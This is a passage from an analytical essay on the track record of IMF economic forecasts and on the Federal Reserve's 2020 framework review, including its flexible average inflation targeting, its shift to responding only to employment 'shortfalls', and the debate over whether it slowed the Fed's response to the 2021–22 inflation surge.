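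Some also said that it was easier to stay close to the private Consensus Forecasts, because their superiors would ask them to justify any gap. If this habit did much harm, moving the IMF's forecasts away from the private average would make them more accurate. Allan Timmermann, an outside economist commissioned by the IMF, tested this in 2006. Moving away made the current-year growth forecasts slightly more accurate for four of the seven largest advanced economies. The next-year inflation forecasts would have been more accurate if they had been closer to the private average. Staying close to the private forecasts therefore seems to have done little harm in ordinary years. But an average over many years is a poor measure of the harm in the rare year when one desk has good reason to predict a recession.

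### How accurate the forecasts were

For *IMF Forecasts* (2014), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office analysed forecasts from 1990 to 2011 and interviewed staff, officials and private analysts. It also surveyed about 125 desk economists, 179 officials from central banks and finance ministries, and 26 private users. The private users were too few to show much about private opinion.

IMF forecasts of growth for the current and following year were about as accurate as private ones. In spring, the two differed little in accuracy. In autumn, the IMF's forecasts were slightly more accurate than private forecasts from September and slightly less accurate than those from October, so the result could depend on a few weeks of extra news. Timing matters even more in comparisons with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which published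 its autumn forecasts almost three months after the IMF on average.

*The Quality of IMF Forecasts*, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's chapter on accuracy, reports the median error in growth forecasts for 1991–2011. A negative error means that growth was lower than forecast.

| Median error (percentage points) | Year ahead, spring | Year ahead, autumn | Current year, spring | Current year, autumn |
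|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years | −0.29 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recession years | −6.27 | −5.73 | −3.69 | −1.52 |
| Other years | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The evaluators concluded that the optimism came mainly from failing to predict recessions and that the IMF had no general bias. They noted that the result depends heavily on the period, since forecasts were mostly too high in the 1990s and too low in the mid-2000s.

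The zeros in the bottom row do not rule out a bias toward optimism. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a recession in which output falls by 3%, and otherwise grows by 4%, so its expected growth is 3.3%. A forecaster who published 3.3% would be 0.7 points too low in normal years and 6.3 points too high in recessions, with no bias on average. A forecaster who always published 4% would be exactly right in normal years but 7 points too high in recessions, and therefore too optimistic on average. The IMF's errors look more like the second forecaster's, although medians can't confirm this. Publishing the most likely outcome is a legitimate choice, but anyone who uses such forecasts to judge whether a government can repay its debts will underestimate the risk that it can't.

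Forecasts for three to five years ahead were weaker. In a sample of 180 countries, they were too high on average in two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, and the bias was statistically significant in 20–30%. They were somewhat less accurate than private forecasts. They rest on estimates of potential output, the level an economy can sustain, and these estimates are revised heavily in later years. In spring 1998, IMF staff estimated that year's potential growth in the United States at 2.3%. By spring 2010 they had raised the estimate to 4.3%, and two years later they had lowered it to 3.5%.

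Three-quarters of the officials surveyed thought the IMF's growth forecasts for their own country were about right. Another 18% thought they were consistently too low and 6% consistently too high, although the record shows that the forecasts tended to be too high. IMF desks that consulted these officials were therefore more likely to hear that their forecasts were too pessimistic than too optimistic.

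### Optimism in the largest loans

When a country borrows from the IMF, staff and the government negotiate a programme of policies, and the forecast is part of it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office examined 103 programmes from 2002 to 2011. In most, the short-term growth forecasts were unbiased or slightly pessimistic. They were significantly too optimistic only in programmes that exceeded the normal lending limits. Those programmes made up less than 15% of the sample but over 80% of the money.

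The people negotiating a large loan have reasons to prefer a high growth forecast. It can encourage other creditors to lend, and it makes the country's debt look easier to repay. Budget forecasts in the same large programmes tended to be too pessimistic, and the evaluators noticed an incentive for this too. The government has to meet a target for the budget deficit but not for growth, so a cautious deficit forecast makes the target easier to hit. If the government misses it anyway, it can blame growth that fell below the forecast.

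This combination is hard to explain just by forecasters not knowing how bad the crisis would be, because weak growth normally makes a deficit larger than expected. But it would also arise if governments cut their budgets more than planned and the cuts slowed the economy.

There are other innocent explanations. Programme forecasts assume that the government will carry out the agreed policies, so they can be wrong if it doesn't. Countries that need very large loans are also in unusually deep crises, which are hard for anyone to forecast. The evaluators could compare growth forecasts directly for nine programmes. At the outset, the IMF was more accurate in some and the private forecasters in others.

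The optimism usually shrank or reversed at the first programme review, about three months later, while private forecasts changed little. Staff may have felt freer to be realistic once the Board had approved the loan. They may also have learned from three months of close contact with the government. A record of what staff expected before the negotiations began would help separate these explanations, because it would show whether their forecast rose during the talks.

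The IMF's own reviews of past programmes did not settle the question either. The evaluators read 42 of them, completed between 2006 and 2013, and found that only one used statistical tests on the forecasts. The others often only listed unexpected shocks, which made it impossible to tell bad luck from consistently optimistic forecasting. Seven of the governments concerned commented on the forecasts, and four complained that they were too optimistic and two that they were too pessimistic.

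### Procedures that staff seldom used

About three-quarters of desk economists said that accuracy was important in choosing a forecasting method. Far fewer measured it. Genberg and colleagues asked how often each desk analysed its past errors statistically:

| Answer | Share of desk economists |
|---|---|
| Every forecast round | 17.6% |
| Once a year | 11.2% |
| At least once since taking the post | 13.6% |
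| Not since taking the post | 45.6% |
| Don't know | 12.0% |

Many interviewees said regular analysis would be useful, though a few feared it would become an "exercise of pointing fingers". The interviewees also had little to gain from it, because their annual appraisals did not cover forecasting and some thought research papers did more for their chances of promotion.

Knowledge about a country was often lost when one economist replaced another. Around 40% of the staff interviewed said that haphazard handovers hindered forecasting. This probably made forecasts less accurate, because the evaluators found that more experienced economists made smaller errors. Knowledge of the country helped most in low-income countries, where data are scarce and forecasts depend more on judgment.

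The IMF had also commissioned outside studies of its forecasts since the 1980s, but it had no set procedure for responding to them. In 2006 Timmermann found that the IMF's forecasts for the United States and Germany helped to predict its errors for other countries, which meant that its country desks were making too little use of information the IMF already had. The evaluators extended the data to 2011 and found the same problem, with forecasts for China now also among the information the desks underused. Some of those years came before the IMF could have acted on Timmermann's advice, so the test is not quite fair, but the IMF could not show that the problem had gone away.

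### What management promised and did

The Board broadly endorsed the evaluation's five recommendations in February 2014, though most directors wanted to weigh the cost of publishing more data. Management's plan, the *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Evaluation* (2015), came out 19 months later. Management must now produce such plans within six months of the Board's discussion, as Bal Gündüz explains in *Gaining Traction*, a history of how the IMF follows up evaluations.

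The IMF's internal auditors checked progress in December 2019 for the IMF's *Tenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2020).

| Recommendation | Main steps planned | Position in December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep commissioning outside studies | A study by the end of 2015, then one every five to eight years | Study finished in late 2018, not yet published |
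| Learn from past errors | Send desks their errors, discuss large ones in policy meetings, improve handovers and training | Desks and reviewers had a tool for comparing errors; discussions and handovers were behind plan |
| Give desks guidance on methods | Build a model to keep medium-term forecasts consistent | Work on the model stopped in 2018 |
| Describe the forecasting process | Post a description online | Done |
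| Publish past forecasts and outcomes | Open two databases to the public | Done |

Management had completed the steps that required publishing something but had more trouble changing how economists worked. Training was an exception, with more than 130 staff signing up for the first run of an online forecasting course.

The plan set aside about seven staff-years up to 2016, more than six of them for the work on medium-term forecasts. That work failed because the model proved too demanding to run for many economies at once. Sending desks a report of their own past errors needed about a twentieth of a staff-year.

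Medium-term forecasts remained the weak point. Timmermann, who had carried out the delayed study, also wrote *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* with three IMF economists (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021). The paper found that short-term forecasts had little bias and were about as accurate as private ones. Forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high, and in up to half of countries a simple average of recent growth would have been more accurate. The 2014 evaluators had found that medium-term forecasts were more accurate than mechanical methods, but they had studied an earlier period and used different methods.

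### Budget cuts and growth after 2010

The best-known case of the IMF learning from its errors came from its own researchers, before the evaluation was finished. After the financial crisis, many European governments planned to reduce their deficits by cutting spending or raising taxes, a policy called fiscal consolidation. Growth was then lower than expected. Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh asked whether the shortfall was greatest where governments had planned the most consolidation. They published their first results in the *World Economic Outlook* of October 2012 and a fuller version in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013).

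They took the IMF's forecasts from spring 2010 for 26 European economies and estimated

growth error = a + b × planned consolidation + residual

The growth error covers 2010 and 2011 together. Planned consolidation is the improvement the IMF expected in the budget balance over the same two years, adjusted for the business cycle and measured as a percentage of GDP. The forecasters already knew of these plans, so b would be zero if they had correctly allowed for the effect on growth.

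The estimate of b was about −1.1, so for each extra 1% of GDP in planned cuts, growth was about 1.1 percentage points lower relative to the forecast. The constant a was about 0.8, so the equation gives an error of −0.3 points for a country planning cuts of 1% of GDP and −3.6 points for one planning 4%. Planned cuts accounted for about half of the variation in the errors.

Blanchard and Leigh favored the explanation that forecasters had underestimated the fiscal multiplier, the amount output changes for each dollar of change in the budget. Forecasters rarely state the multiplier they assume, but other evidence suggested it was about 0.5. If governments cut roughly as much as they had planned, adding the error of 1.1 gives a true multiplier of about 1.6 early in the crisis. High multipliers were plausible at the time because central banks had little room to lower interest rates to offset the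 cuts.

The *Financial Times* objected that the first results depended on including Greece and Germany and on the choice of years. With only 26 countries, one or two can strongly influence the results. Blanchard and Leigh responded by applying several methods that limit the weight of unusual cases, and the relationship still held. It was weaker in later years, perhaps because multipliers had fallen or because forecasters had learned.

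A harder objection is that the planned cuts may not have caused the forecast errors. Countries that planned the largest cuts were often those with the weakest banks and the most worrying debts. When the euro area's debt crisis worsened after spring 2010, they would have suffered most even if the multiplier had been 0.5. The European Commission made a similar argument, pointing to rising government borrowing costs. Blanchard and Leigh controlled for initial debt, banking crises and other signs of stress, and the coefficient changed little. But these measures capture only part of how exposed a country was to a crisis that had yet to unfold. The evidence that larger planned cuts went with larger forecast errors is therefore stronger than the evidence for the estimated multiplier.

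The size of the multiplier mattered for policy because an economist who assumes too small a multiplier will underestimate how much budget cuts reduce output. The evaluation office later judged that the IMF's support for consolidation in some of the largest advanced economies in 2010–11 had been premature. Blanchard and Leigh did not conclude that governments should avoid consolidation, since that also depends on debt and on how harmful delay would be.

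To find this pattern, the researchers needed forecasts made at the same time for many countries, and a record of the policies those forecasts assumed. They could not have found it from one country's errors, because a growth shortfall like Greece's has many possible explanations.

### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

In October 2021 IMF staff expected consumer prices in 2022 to rise by 2.3% in advanced economies and 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. They rose by about 7.3% and 9.8%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which pushed up food and energy prices, explains part of the miss, but forecasts had already been too low in 2021.

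Two IMF economists, Christoffer Koch and Diaa Noureldin, analysed the errors from the start of 2021 to the third quarter of 2022 in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (2023). They found that forecasts were biased downward and that staff revised them too slowly as news came in. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, they linked the errors of 2021 to four developments: demand recovered faster than expected, supply chains were strained, consumers had switched from services to goods, and employers were short of workers.

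These explanations rely on information that became available later. Koch and Noureldin compared the errors with the support packages governments announced in 2020 to see whether forecasters could have done better at the time. Among advanced economies, core inflation exceeded the forecast by more where the package was larger. Forecasters had apparently again underestimated the effect of an unusually large budget change, this time one that added to demand. Koch and Noureldin warned that the result depended on a few large economies, much the same weakness that critics had seen in Blanchard and Leigh's work.

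By then desks had been receiving reports of their past errors for about seven years. Inflation had been low and stable in most advanced economies throughout that time, so desks could have learned little from those reports about how prices would respond to a shock of this size.

The evidence since then is mixed. Aktuğ and Rezghi's 2025 evaluation found that the IMF's forecasts overreact to news, whereas its revisions in 2021–22 were slow. In 2026 war pushed up energy prices again. That October the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026), slightly higher than its previous forecast, because advanced economies had withstood the energy shock better than its staff had expected (eNCA, *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook*, 2026). The October *World Economic Outlook* also has a chapter on lessons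 from past cost-of-living crises.

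## The Federal Reserve's 2019–2020 framework review

The IMF's evaluators judged forecasts and advice after the event. In 2019 and 2020, the Federal Reserve's policymakers reviewed their own framework and had to choose a strategy for future conditions. They adopted a framework suited to an economy with too little inflation. Seven months later, inflation rose above 2% and kept climbing.

### Low inflation and little room to cut

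Congress requires the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. In January 2012 the FOMC published a short statement of how it understood those goals, defining stable prices as 2% inflation. Members regarded the statement as "quasi-constitutional" and changed little in it over the next seven years. Inflation averaged only about 1.35% from 2012 to 2019, according to *The Origins, Structure, and Results of the Federal Reserve's 2019–20 Review* (Gourio, Johannsen and López-Salido, 2025), a history by Fed economists.

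A miss of that size does little harm by itself. It worried the Fed because of the effective lower bound, the level near zero below which a central bank cannot usefully cut its interest rate, since savers can hold cash instead. The Fed had cut its rate by 5.5 percentage points in the 2001 downturn and by 5 points in the 2008 one, but in mid-2019 the rate was only slightly above 2%.

Rates were low mainly because of a fall in the neutral rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Fed policymakers' median estimate of it fell from 2.25% in January 2012 to 0.5% in 2020. Nobody can observe the neutral rate, and the risk of hitting the lower bound depended heavily on it. *Strengthening the current framework in view of the ELB*, a staff memo for the review by Duarte, Johannsen and colleagues, collected eight model estimates of the chance of reaching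 the bound by the end of 2029, ranging from 12% to 68%. In one model, lowering the neutral rate from 1.5% to 0.5% raised the chance from 19% to 41%.

Low inflation makes the lower bound on interest rates more harmful. Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus the inflation they expect. If the Fed's rate is zero and people expect 2% inflation, the real rate is −2%. If they come to expect only 1%, the real rate rises to −1%, and the Fed cannot cut its rate to offset the increase. The higher real rate then reduces spending, which pushes inflation down further. The Fed feared this spiral, although Americans' long-term expectations had slipped only a little.

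Meanwhile unemployment kept falling without pushing up inflation. The Phillips curve, which describes the relationship between the two, seemed to have become nearly flat. From December 2015 the Fed had raised rates before inflation reached 2%, partly because it expected a tight labour market to drive prices up, but by 2019 that reasoning looked doubtful.

### Who ran the review and who could object

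The Fed announced the review in November 2018. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, commissioned it, and Richard Clarida, the vice chair, led it. Thomas Laubach, the head of the monetary affairs staff, oversaw the research. They asked whether the Fed should make up for past misses of its inflation goal, whether it had enough tools, and how it could explain its policy better. Powell expected "evolution rather than revolution".

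The review took the Fed's legal mandate, its structure and its 2% inflation goal as given. That ruled out raising the goal, the most direct way to give the Fed more room to cut interest rates in a recession. With a 3% goal and the same neutral real rate, normal interest rates would be a percentage point higher, so the Fed could cut them by one more point. Inflation would also be permanently higher, but weighing that drawback against the extra room to cut was outside the review's scope.

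The Fed has no counterpart to the IMF's evaluation office. Academics presented papers at a conference in Chicago in June 2019, and a journal published most of them, but the academics had no formal role in judging the staff's research or the draft statement. Staff presented 13 memos to the Committee, and the Federal Reserve's *System Analytical Work* lists only Fed employees as authors.

The five governors and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks were best placed to object. The presidents have some independence from the chair because their own banks' directors choose them, subject to the governors' approval. The statement's standing depended on nearly everyone supporting it, so Powell settled much of the wording privately. The transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on July 28–29, 2020* shows Clarida telling colleagues that the draft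 reflected what they had said to the chair in "no fewer than 45 individual bilateral conversations". The transcripts cover only formal meetings, so they reveal little about what members objected to in those talks.

### From public events to a new statement

The Fed held fifteen public events, called Fed Listens, where policymakers heard how the economy was affecting workers, employers and community groups. The most common message was that the long expansion was finally helping people who had struggled to find jobs. Some employers had lowered their educational requirements or become more willing to hire people with criminal records. Participants rarely mentioned inflation, and many did not understand why the Fed considered it too low.

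In December 2019, FOMC members acknowledged that the public might feel differently if inflation ran well above 2%. After a decade of low inflation, the Fed could learn a lot from its Fed Listens events about how unemployment harms people, but very little about how inflation does.

The staff presented their work at five FOMC meetings, and Gourio and colleagues describe how the Committee reacted.

| Meeting | Subject of the staff's work | Committee's reaction |
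|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Policy since the financial crisis | The framework had worked well overall, but the lower bound could still cause trouble |
| September 2019 | Making up for past inflation misses | Most were open to inflation averaging 2%, but wary of rigid rules |
| October 2019 | Tools for use at the lower bound | Keep bond purchases and guidance about future rates; negative rates unattractive |
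| December 2019 and January 2020 | Measures of full employment, effects on different households, financial stability, target ranges for inflation | Use regulation first against financial risks; no common view on ranges |

Members received a first draft of the new statement in February 2020. After the pandemic arrived, the Fed cut its rate by 1.5 percentage points in March, to the lower bound. Policymakers resumed work on the draft that summer and first discussed it as a group on 28 July. They voted to adopt it on 27 August, outside a regular meeting, and Powell presented it the same day. They also committed to holding a public review roughly every five years.

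### Inflation that averages 2%

Under the old framework, the Fed aimed for 2% inflation regardless of past misses. After five years of inflation at 1.5%, it would still aim for 2%. In the new statement, the Committee sought inflation that "averages 2 percent over time". After a long spell below 2%, it would "likely aim to achieve inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time". Powell called this a flexible form of average inflation targeting.

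Suppose prices start at 100. After five years of 2% inflation they reach 110.4, and after five years at 1.5% they reach 107.7, about 2.4% lower. To get back to the 2% path within another five years, inflation has to average 2.5%:

1.02¹⁰ ÷ 1.015⁵ ≈ 1.132 ≈ 1.025⁵

The required inflation rate depends on how quickly the Fed makes up the gap and how far back it counts. Making it up over two years requires about 3.3%, and over ten about 2.25%. Eight years of 1.35% inflation, roughly the actual record from 2012 to 2019, leave prices about 5% below the path, and making that up in five years requires inflation of about 3%. The Committee specified neither period, so its statement was compatible with any of these rates.

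The benefit is supposed to come during the recession, before inflation overshoots. If people believe that the Fed will later allow inflation above 2%, they expect higher inflation now, and the real interest rate falls even though the Fed's rate is stuck at zero. Once the economy has recovered, the Fed has already had that benefit and would be tempted to go back to 2%. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent. Duarte and colleagues advised that the promise would be more credible if the public could verify whether the Fed had kept it. A statement without numbers or dates made it difficult to verify.

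The Committee also committed only to making up for low inflation, and said nothing about following high inflation with a period below 2%. Under such a policy, five years of 1.5% inflation could be followed by five years at 2.5%, for an average of 2%, but five years at 3% could be followed by five years at 2%, for an average of 2.5%. A central bank that makes up only its undershoots will therefore average more than 2% unless something else regularly pushes inflation down. The Fed expected the lower bound on interest rates to do that, so its case for a one-sided policy depended on interest rates staying low.

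Policymakers disagreed about what they had promised. At the July meeting, Clarida said he took "average" to refer only to the sentence about aiming for inflation moderately above 2% after a long undershoot. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, expected the overshoot to last only as long as it took to keep inflation expectations at 2%. Governor Lael Brainard noted that some colleagues found the word "average" too formulaic and others too vague. She thought the five-year review could replace a fixed averaging period, since the Committee could then refine or abandon the approach. Brookings reports that the Committee abandoned both the approach and the new wording on employment at the first such review, in 2025.

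### From "deviations" to "shortfalls"

The Committee had aimed in its old statement to reduce "deviations" of employment from its maximum level, which could mean too much employment as well as too little. In the new statement it aimed to reduce only "shortfalls". In January 2019 the median policymaker estimated the long-run normal unemployment rate at 4.4%. With unemployment at 5.4%, the Fed had a reason to support the economy under both wordings. With unemployment at 3.6%, it had a reason to raise rates under the old wording, but under the new wording only if inflation was rising too much or other risks had appeared.

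The Committee also dropped from the statement its estimate of normal unemployment and its promise to take a "balanced approach" when its two goals conflicted. Members had interpreted that phrase differently. These changes had some precedent. For several years before the review, staff had regularly shown the Committee simulations that penalised unemployment only when it was too high.

Brainard used recent experience to argue for the change. In late 2015 unemployment reached roughly 5%, which policymakers then considered normal. She argued that if the Fed had stopped supporting the economy then, it would have abandoned much of the working-age population. Because the labour market kept improving, another 3.5 million Americans of prime working age joined the labour force, and unemployment among Black Americans fell by a further 3.5 percentage points.

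Rosengren would have kept "deviations". He said that if the normal unemployment rate had fallen, the Fed had simply misjudged it, and that the Fed still needed an estimate of full employment to tell whether there was a shortfall. He also warned that inflation and financial trouble can lag behind the labour market, so the Fed might end up "behind the curve". He was mainly concerned about financial trouble, and he accepted the statement because it gave more attention to financial stability. But the lag also matters for inflation, because rate rises work slowly. A central bank that waits for inflation before reacting to a tight labour market will still be fighting that inflation long afterwards.

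### Which futures the staff tested

The staff tested averaging in two memos for the September 2019 meeting. Arias, Bodenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Alternative Strategies*, simulated a mild recession beginning in late 2019. Weak demand raised unemployment by two points to above 5.5%, and inflation fell from 1.6% to 1.2%. They compared how the economy would fare if the Fed set its rate each quarter by one of these rules:

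standard rule: rate = 0.85 × last rate + 0.15 × [r + π + gap + 0.5 × (π − 2)]

averaging rule: rate = 0.85 × last rate + 0.15 × [r + π + gap + T × (average π over T years − 2)]

Here r is the neutral rate, π is inflation over the past year, and the gap measures how far output is above its sustainable level. If a rule gives a rate below the lower bound, the Fed sets its rate at the bound. The averaging rule accounts for past misses by multiplying the average miss by T, which gives the total miss over the period. After eight years of 1.5% inflation, the final term is −0.25 in the standard rule and −4 in an eight-year averaging rule. With everything else unchanged, the averaging rule would eventually make the interest rate 3.75 percentage points lower.

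Averaging softened the recession in these simulations, and longer averaging periods softened it more. But a rule that made up for every past miss would have required the Fed to keep its rate below neutral for almost twenty years.

The staff also tested the strategies against random shocks to supply as well as demand, drawn from the historical pattern. They scored each strategy by how far unemployment and inflation strayed from their desired levels. The table gives the scores relative to the standard rule, and lower is better.

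| Strategy | Fed's main model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eight-year averaging, both directions | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Eight-year averaging, undershoots only | 0.95 | 0.84 |

In the Fed's main model, the one-sided strategy closest to what the Committee later adopted improved the score by 5%. The September minutes, reproduced in TrendMacro (2019), record many members' view that the strategies brought "only modest benefits" in the simulations.

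Surges of inflation were therefore possible in the simulations, but they must have been rare. Under the one-sided strategy, simulated inflation in 2029 averaged about 2.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points in the main model and 1.6 in the other. If the outcomes were roughly bell-shaped, inflation above 6% would occur in fewer than one run in 20,000 in the main model and about one in 120 in the other. Policymakers could not tell how a strategy performed in those few runs from its average score.

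Arias and colleagues worked through one case that began with inflation above 2%. They reversed the sign of the previous eight years' misses and then started the same mild recession. Under a strategy that made up for overshoots as well as shortfalls, the Fed would have raised rates as the recession began, and unemployment would have peaked higher than under the standard rule. This is a good argument against making up for overshoots, but past inflation in this example was only modestly above 2%, and the danger ahead was still a recession.

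The companion memo by Hebden, Herbst and colleagues, *How Robust Are the Alternative Strategies to Key Alternative Assumptions*, examined what would happen if the public did not understand the new strategy. Averaging kept most of its benefits as long as financial markets understood it. If nobody did, it gave no help early in the recession and overheated the economy later. The staff also considered the possibility that long-run expectations would begin to follow actual inflation. An overshoot could then push expectations above 2%, and under a one-sided strategy the Fed would let the overshoot persist. The staff thought this risk might be limited, because in a survey experiment people's long-run expectations had reacted less to unusually high inflation than to unusually low inflation.

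These checks were serious, but they all started from low inflation. Even when the staff considered errors in estimating the normal rate of unemployment, they discussed the case in which the Fed's estimate is too high and it keeps policy too tight. The opposite mistake, which many economists blame for part of the inflation of the 1970s, is more dangerous for a central bank that has promised to respond only to shortfalls. Hebden and colleagues acknowledged that the fall in demand they studied was "only one among many adverse scenarios" and that a makeup strategy would need safety valves for temporary disruptions.

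Neither memo contained a scenario in which a shortage of goods or a burst of spending pushed inflation far above 2% while the Fed was committed to an overshoot. The staff could have run one without predicting the pandemic, because their models already included supply shocks and the 1970s were a precedent. It would have shown how long the Fed might wait before raising rates and how much higher inflation would go as a result.

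The Committee also adopted a strategy the staff had not simulated. Clarida told the July meeting that, after the September briefing, members had unanimously rejected any formal price-level target and any average over a fixed period. The simulated rules specified how much makeup was due and when it ended, while the adopted strategy left both to the Committee's judgment. Simulating that strategy would first require an assumption about how the Committee would use its judgment.

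By August 2020 the simulations were a year old, and the pandemic had disrupted supply as well as demand. Policymakers mostly thought the pandemic confirmed their fears, since rates were back at the lower bound and inflation was below 2%. Clarida cited staff projections in which core inflation would be below the goal in 169 of the 180 months to 2023. That December, officials still saw too little inflation as the main risk to prices (Axios, *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response*, 2026).

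### Hetzel's objection

Robert Hetzel, an economist at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, published one of the fullest criticisms of the review in February 2021, before inflation took off. The Fed had concluded that it raised rates too early after 2015 and should in future wait for inflation to appear. Hetzel argued in *The Recovery from the Great Recession* (2021) that this was the wrong lesson.

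Hetzel argued that the Fed's mistake came earlier. Policymakers had not realised how far the neutral rate had fallen, so they thought their policy was stimulating the economy when it was holding it back. In January 2010 they forecast growth of about 4% for both 2011 and 2012, but actual growth was about 1.5%. The later rate rises helped to keep prices stable, which supported a large fall in unemployment. Inflation expectations had stayed anchored, and bond purchases and guidance about future rates had worked at the lower bound. Hetzel therefore saw no need to aim for higher inflation, and he thought the Fed was giving up a safeguard that had served it since the 1980s.

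The Fed had a good answer to part of this. Inflation had missed the goal for most of a decade, so the Fed's policy had hardly succeeded by its own standard. Hetzel's explanation also supports the Fed's worry about the neutral rate, since a lower neutral rate leaves less room to cut interest rates.

His defence of early rate rises is harder to dismiss. If the Fed raises rates in time to prevent inflation, the rises look unnecessary, much as a recession warning looks false when policymakers act on it. The Phillips curve may have looked flat for the same reason. Gourio and colleagues mention research suggesting that inflation may have stopped responding to unemployment because monetary policy was stabilising inflation. In that case the curve could steepen once the Fed changed its behaviour. The record of the 2010s could not show which explanation was right, because the Fed had been raising rates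 early for much of the time that unemployment was low.

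## How the Fed's 2020 framework fared and why it was rewritten

Inflation passed 2% in March 2021, a month after Hetzel published his criticism, and the FOMC waited another year to raise its interest rate. By June 2022 inflation had reached 6.8%, its highest level in four decades. The Committee dropped the main changes of 2020 at its next review, in 2025. Economists still disagree about whether the Fed was slow to act because of the new framework, the promises it attached to the framework, or bad forecasts.

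### From the new statement to the first rate rise

The August 2020 statement gave no conditions for raising rates. The Committee supplied them on 16 September, at its first meeting under the new framework. It expected to keep its rate at 0–0.25% until three conditions held at once: employment had reached its maximum, inflation had risen to 2%, and inflation was on track to "moderately exceed" 2% for some time. Such an announcement, which economists call forward guidance, makes long-term borrowing cheaper straight away by persuading investors that rates will stay low.

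Two members voted against it. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed wanted a promise to wait until inflation had reached 2% on a sustained basis. Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed wanted the Committee to "retain greater policy flexibility". The announcement let the Committee change course if risks to its goals emerged, but the Committee never used this escape clause. In December 2020 the Committee added that it would buy at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" toward its goals. It later made clear that it would give plenty of warning before it started winding down these purchases, and would finish winding them down before raising rates.

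The guidance would have suited a slow recovery with low inflation, like that of the 2010s. *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (Eggertsson and Kohn, 2023) shows that in September 2020 officials expected unemployment to take more than three years to return to normal, and inflation to take as long to reach 2%. Unemployment had already fallen from 14.7% in April 2020 to 6.1% by March 2021, when Congress passed a relief package of about $1.9 trillion. Households were spending more on goods than before the pandemic, and producers could not keep up.

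The Committee kept the September wording until December 2021. The table shows what it knew at three meetings.

| Meeting | Core inflation, past year | Latest unemployment rate | Committee's forecast of core inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 3.6% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| December 2021 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| March 2022 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

In September 2021, even the members most worried about inflation spoke only of raising rates by the end of 2022. In December, the Committee agreed that the inflation conditions for raising rates had been more than met, but it still chose to wait for maximum employment. In March 2022, it judged that employment had reached that level and raised the rate for the first time. Further increases followed quickly, and by July 2023 the rate had risen by a total of 5.25 percentage points.

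### What the Fed's documents show

Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve’s 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, read the Committee's statements and minutes and its leaders' speeches from August 2020 to the end of 2022 to find the reasons officials gave for waiting. They checked four changes in the Fed's approach against these documents.

Romer and Romer found that the two best-known changes made little difference. Targeting average inflation could delay a rate rise only while the average was too low, and that did not last long. By May 2021 inflation had averaged 3.8% a year since the Fed adopted the framework, and 2.6% since February 2020, before the pandemic. The promise to respond only to "shortfalls" of employment didn't matter either, because it concerned periods when employment was above its maximum, and they found no official who argued before the first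 rate rise that it was.

They put more blame on two changes that were harder to see in the statement. Officials had begun to describe maximum employment more ambitiously, as a "broad-based and inclusive goal" that required a very strong labour market. In September 2021 John Williams, president of the New York Fed, noted that vacancies were high and many people were leaving their jobs, but concluded that there was still "a long way to go". Officials had also turned against raising rates pre-emptively in response to forecast inflation.

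The December 2021 meeting is the best evidence for the second point. Officials expected inflation to stay above 2% for several years and unemployment to fall to 3.5% by the end of 2022. Most thought the economy could reach maximum employment "relatively soon". A rate rise takes longer than that to have much effect, so one made in December would have begun to work at about the right time. The rate also had to rise by about 2.5 points to reach the level officials considered normal, which would take several meetings. By waiting, the Committee made sure it would still be stimulating the economy after it had met both goals.

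Employ America (2025), a group that campaigns for full employment, reads the same documents differently. In the speech that Romer and Romer quote, Williams went on to say that "job postings are not jobs" and that a full recovery meant more people in work, not just lower unemployment. In September 2021 the share of people of prime working age with jobs was still two percentage points below its 2019 average. Officials had also become only slightly more optimistic about long-run unemployment, with their median estimate falling from 4.1% at the end of 2019 to 4.0% in 2021.

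Prime-age employment recovered and later settled above its 2019 average, so officials were right that many more people could work. This does not show that they were right to hold rates near zero until that happened, and Employ America acknowledges that the Fed may have pushed the recovery too fast. Romer and Romer's evidence that the Committee waited to meet its employment goal before raising rates is stronger than their evidence that the goal had become unrealistic.

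### A built-in bias

Gauti Eggertsson of Brown University and Don Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, think the framework itself was biased toward inflation because its inflation averaging and its employment goal were both one-sided.

Suppose employment is equally likely to end up one point above or one point below the level the Fed aims for. If the Fed dislikes misses in both directions equally, it does best to aim at maximum employment. If it counts only shortfalls, it does best to aim at least one point higher, because then it never falls short. Employment will then be above its maximum on average, and inflation will be higher as a result.

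The Fed wanted some of this bias to offset the effect of the lower bound, and expected it to do little harm because the Phillips curve seemed nearly flat. Eggertsson and Kohn cite evidence that the curve becomes steep when workers are very scarce. A small overshoot of employment would then raise inflation far more than the Fed had assumed.

Eggertsson and Kohn suggest that the one-sided goal may also have affected how officials read the data. A committee that fears employment shortfalls more than overshoots will give extra weight to signs of weakness, even if the signs of strength seem more reliable. In 2021 the signs conflicted. Unemployment and participation suggested that the labour market still had room to grow. But there were 0.88 vacancies for every unemployed person in March, against an average of 0.63 from 1993 to 2008. The figure passed 1 in May and reached 1.6 by December. Kaplan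 and researchers at his bank warned in May that the market was already tight. Nobody has shown that the Committee discounted the vacancies because of the one-sided goal, and Eggertsson and Kohn offer this only as an idea worth studying.

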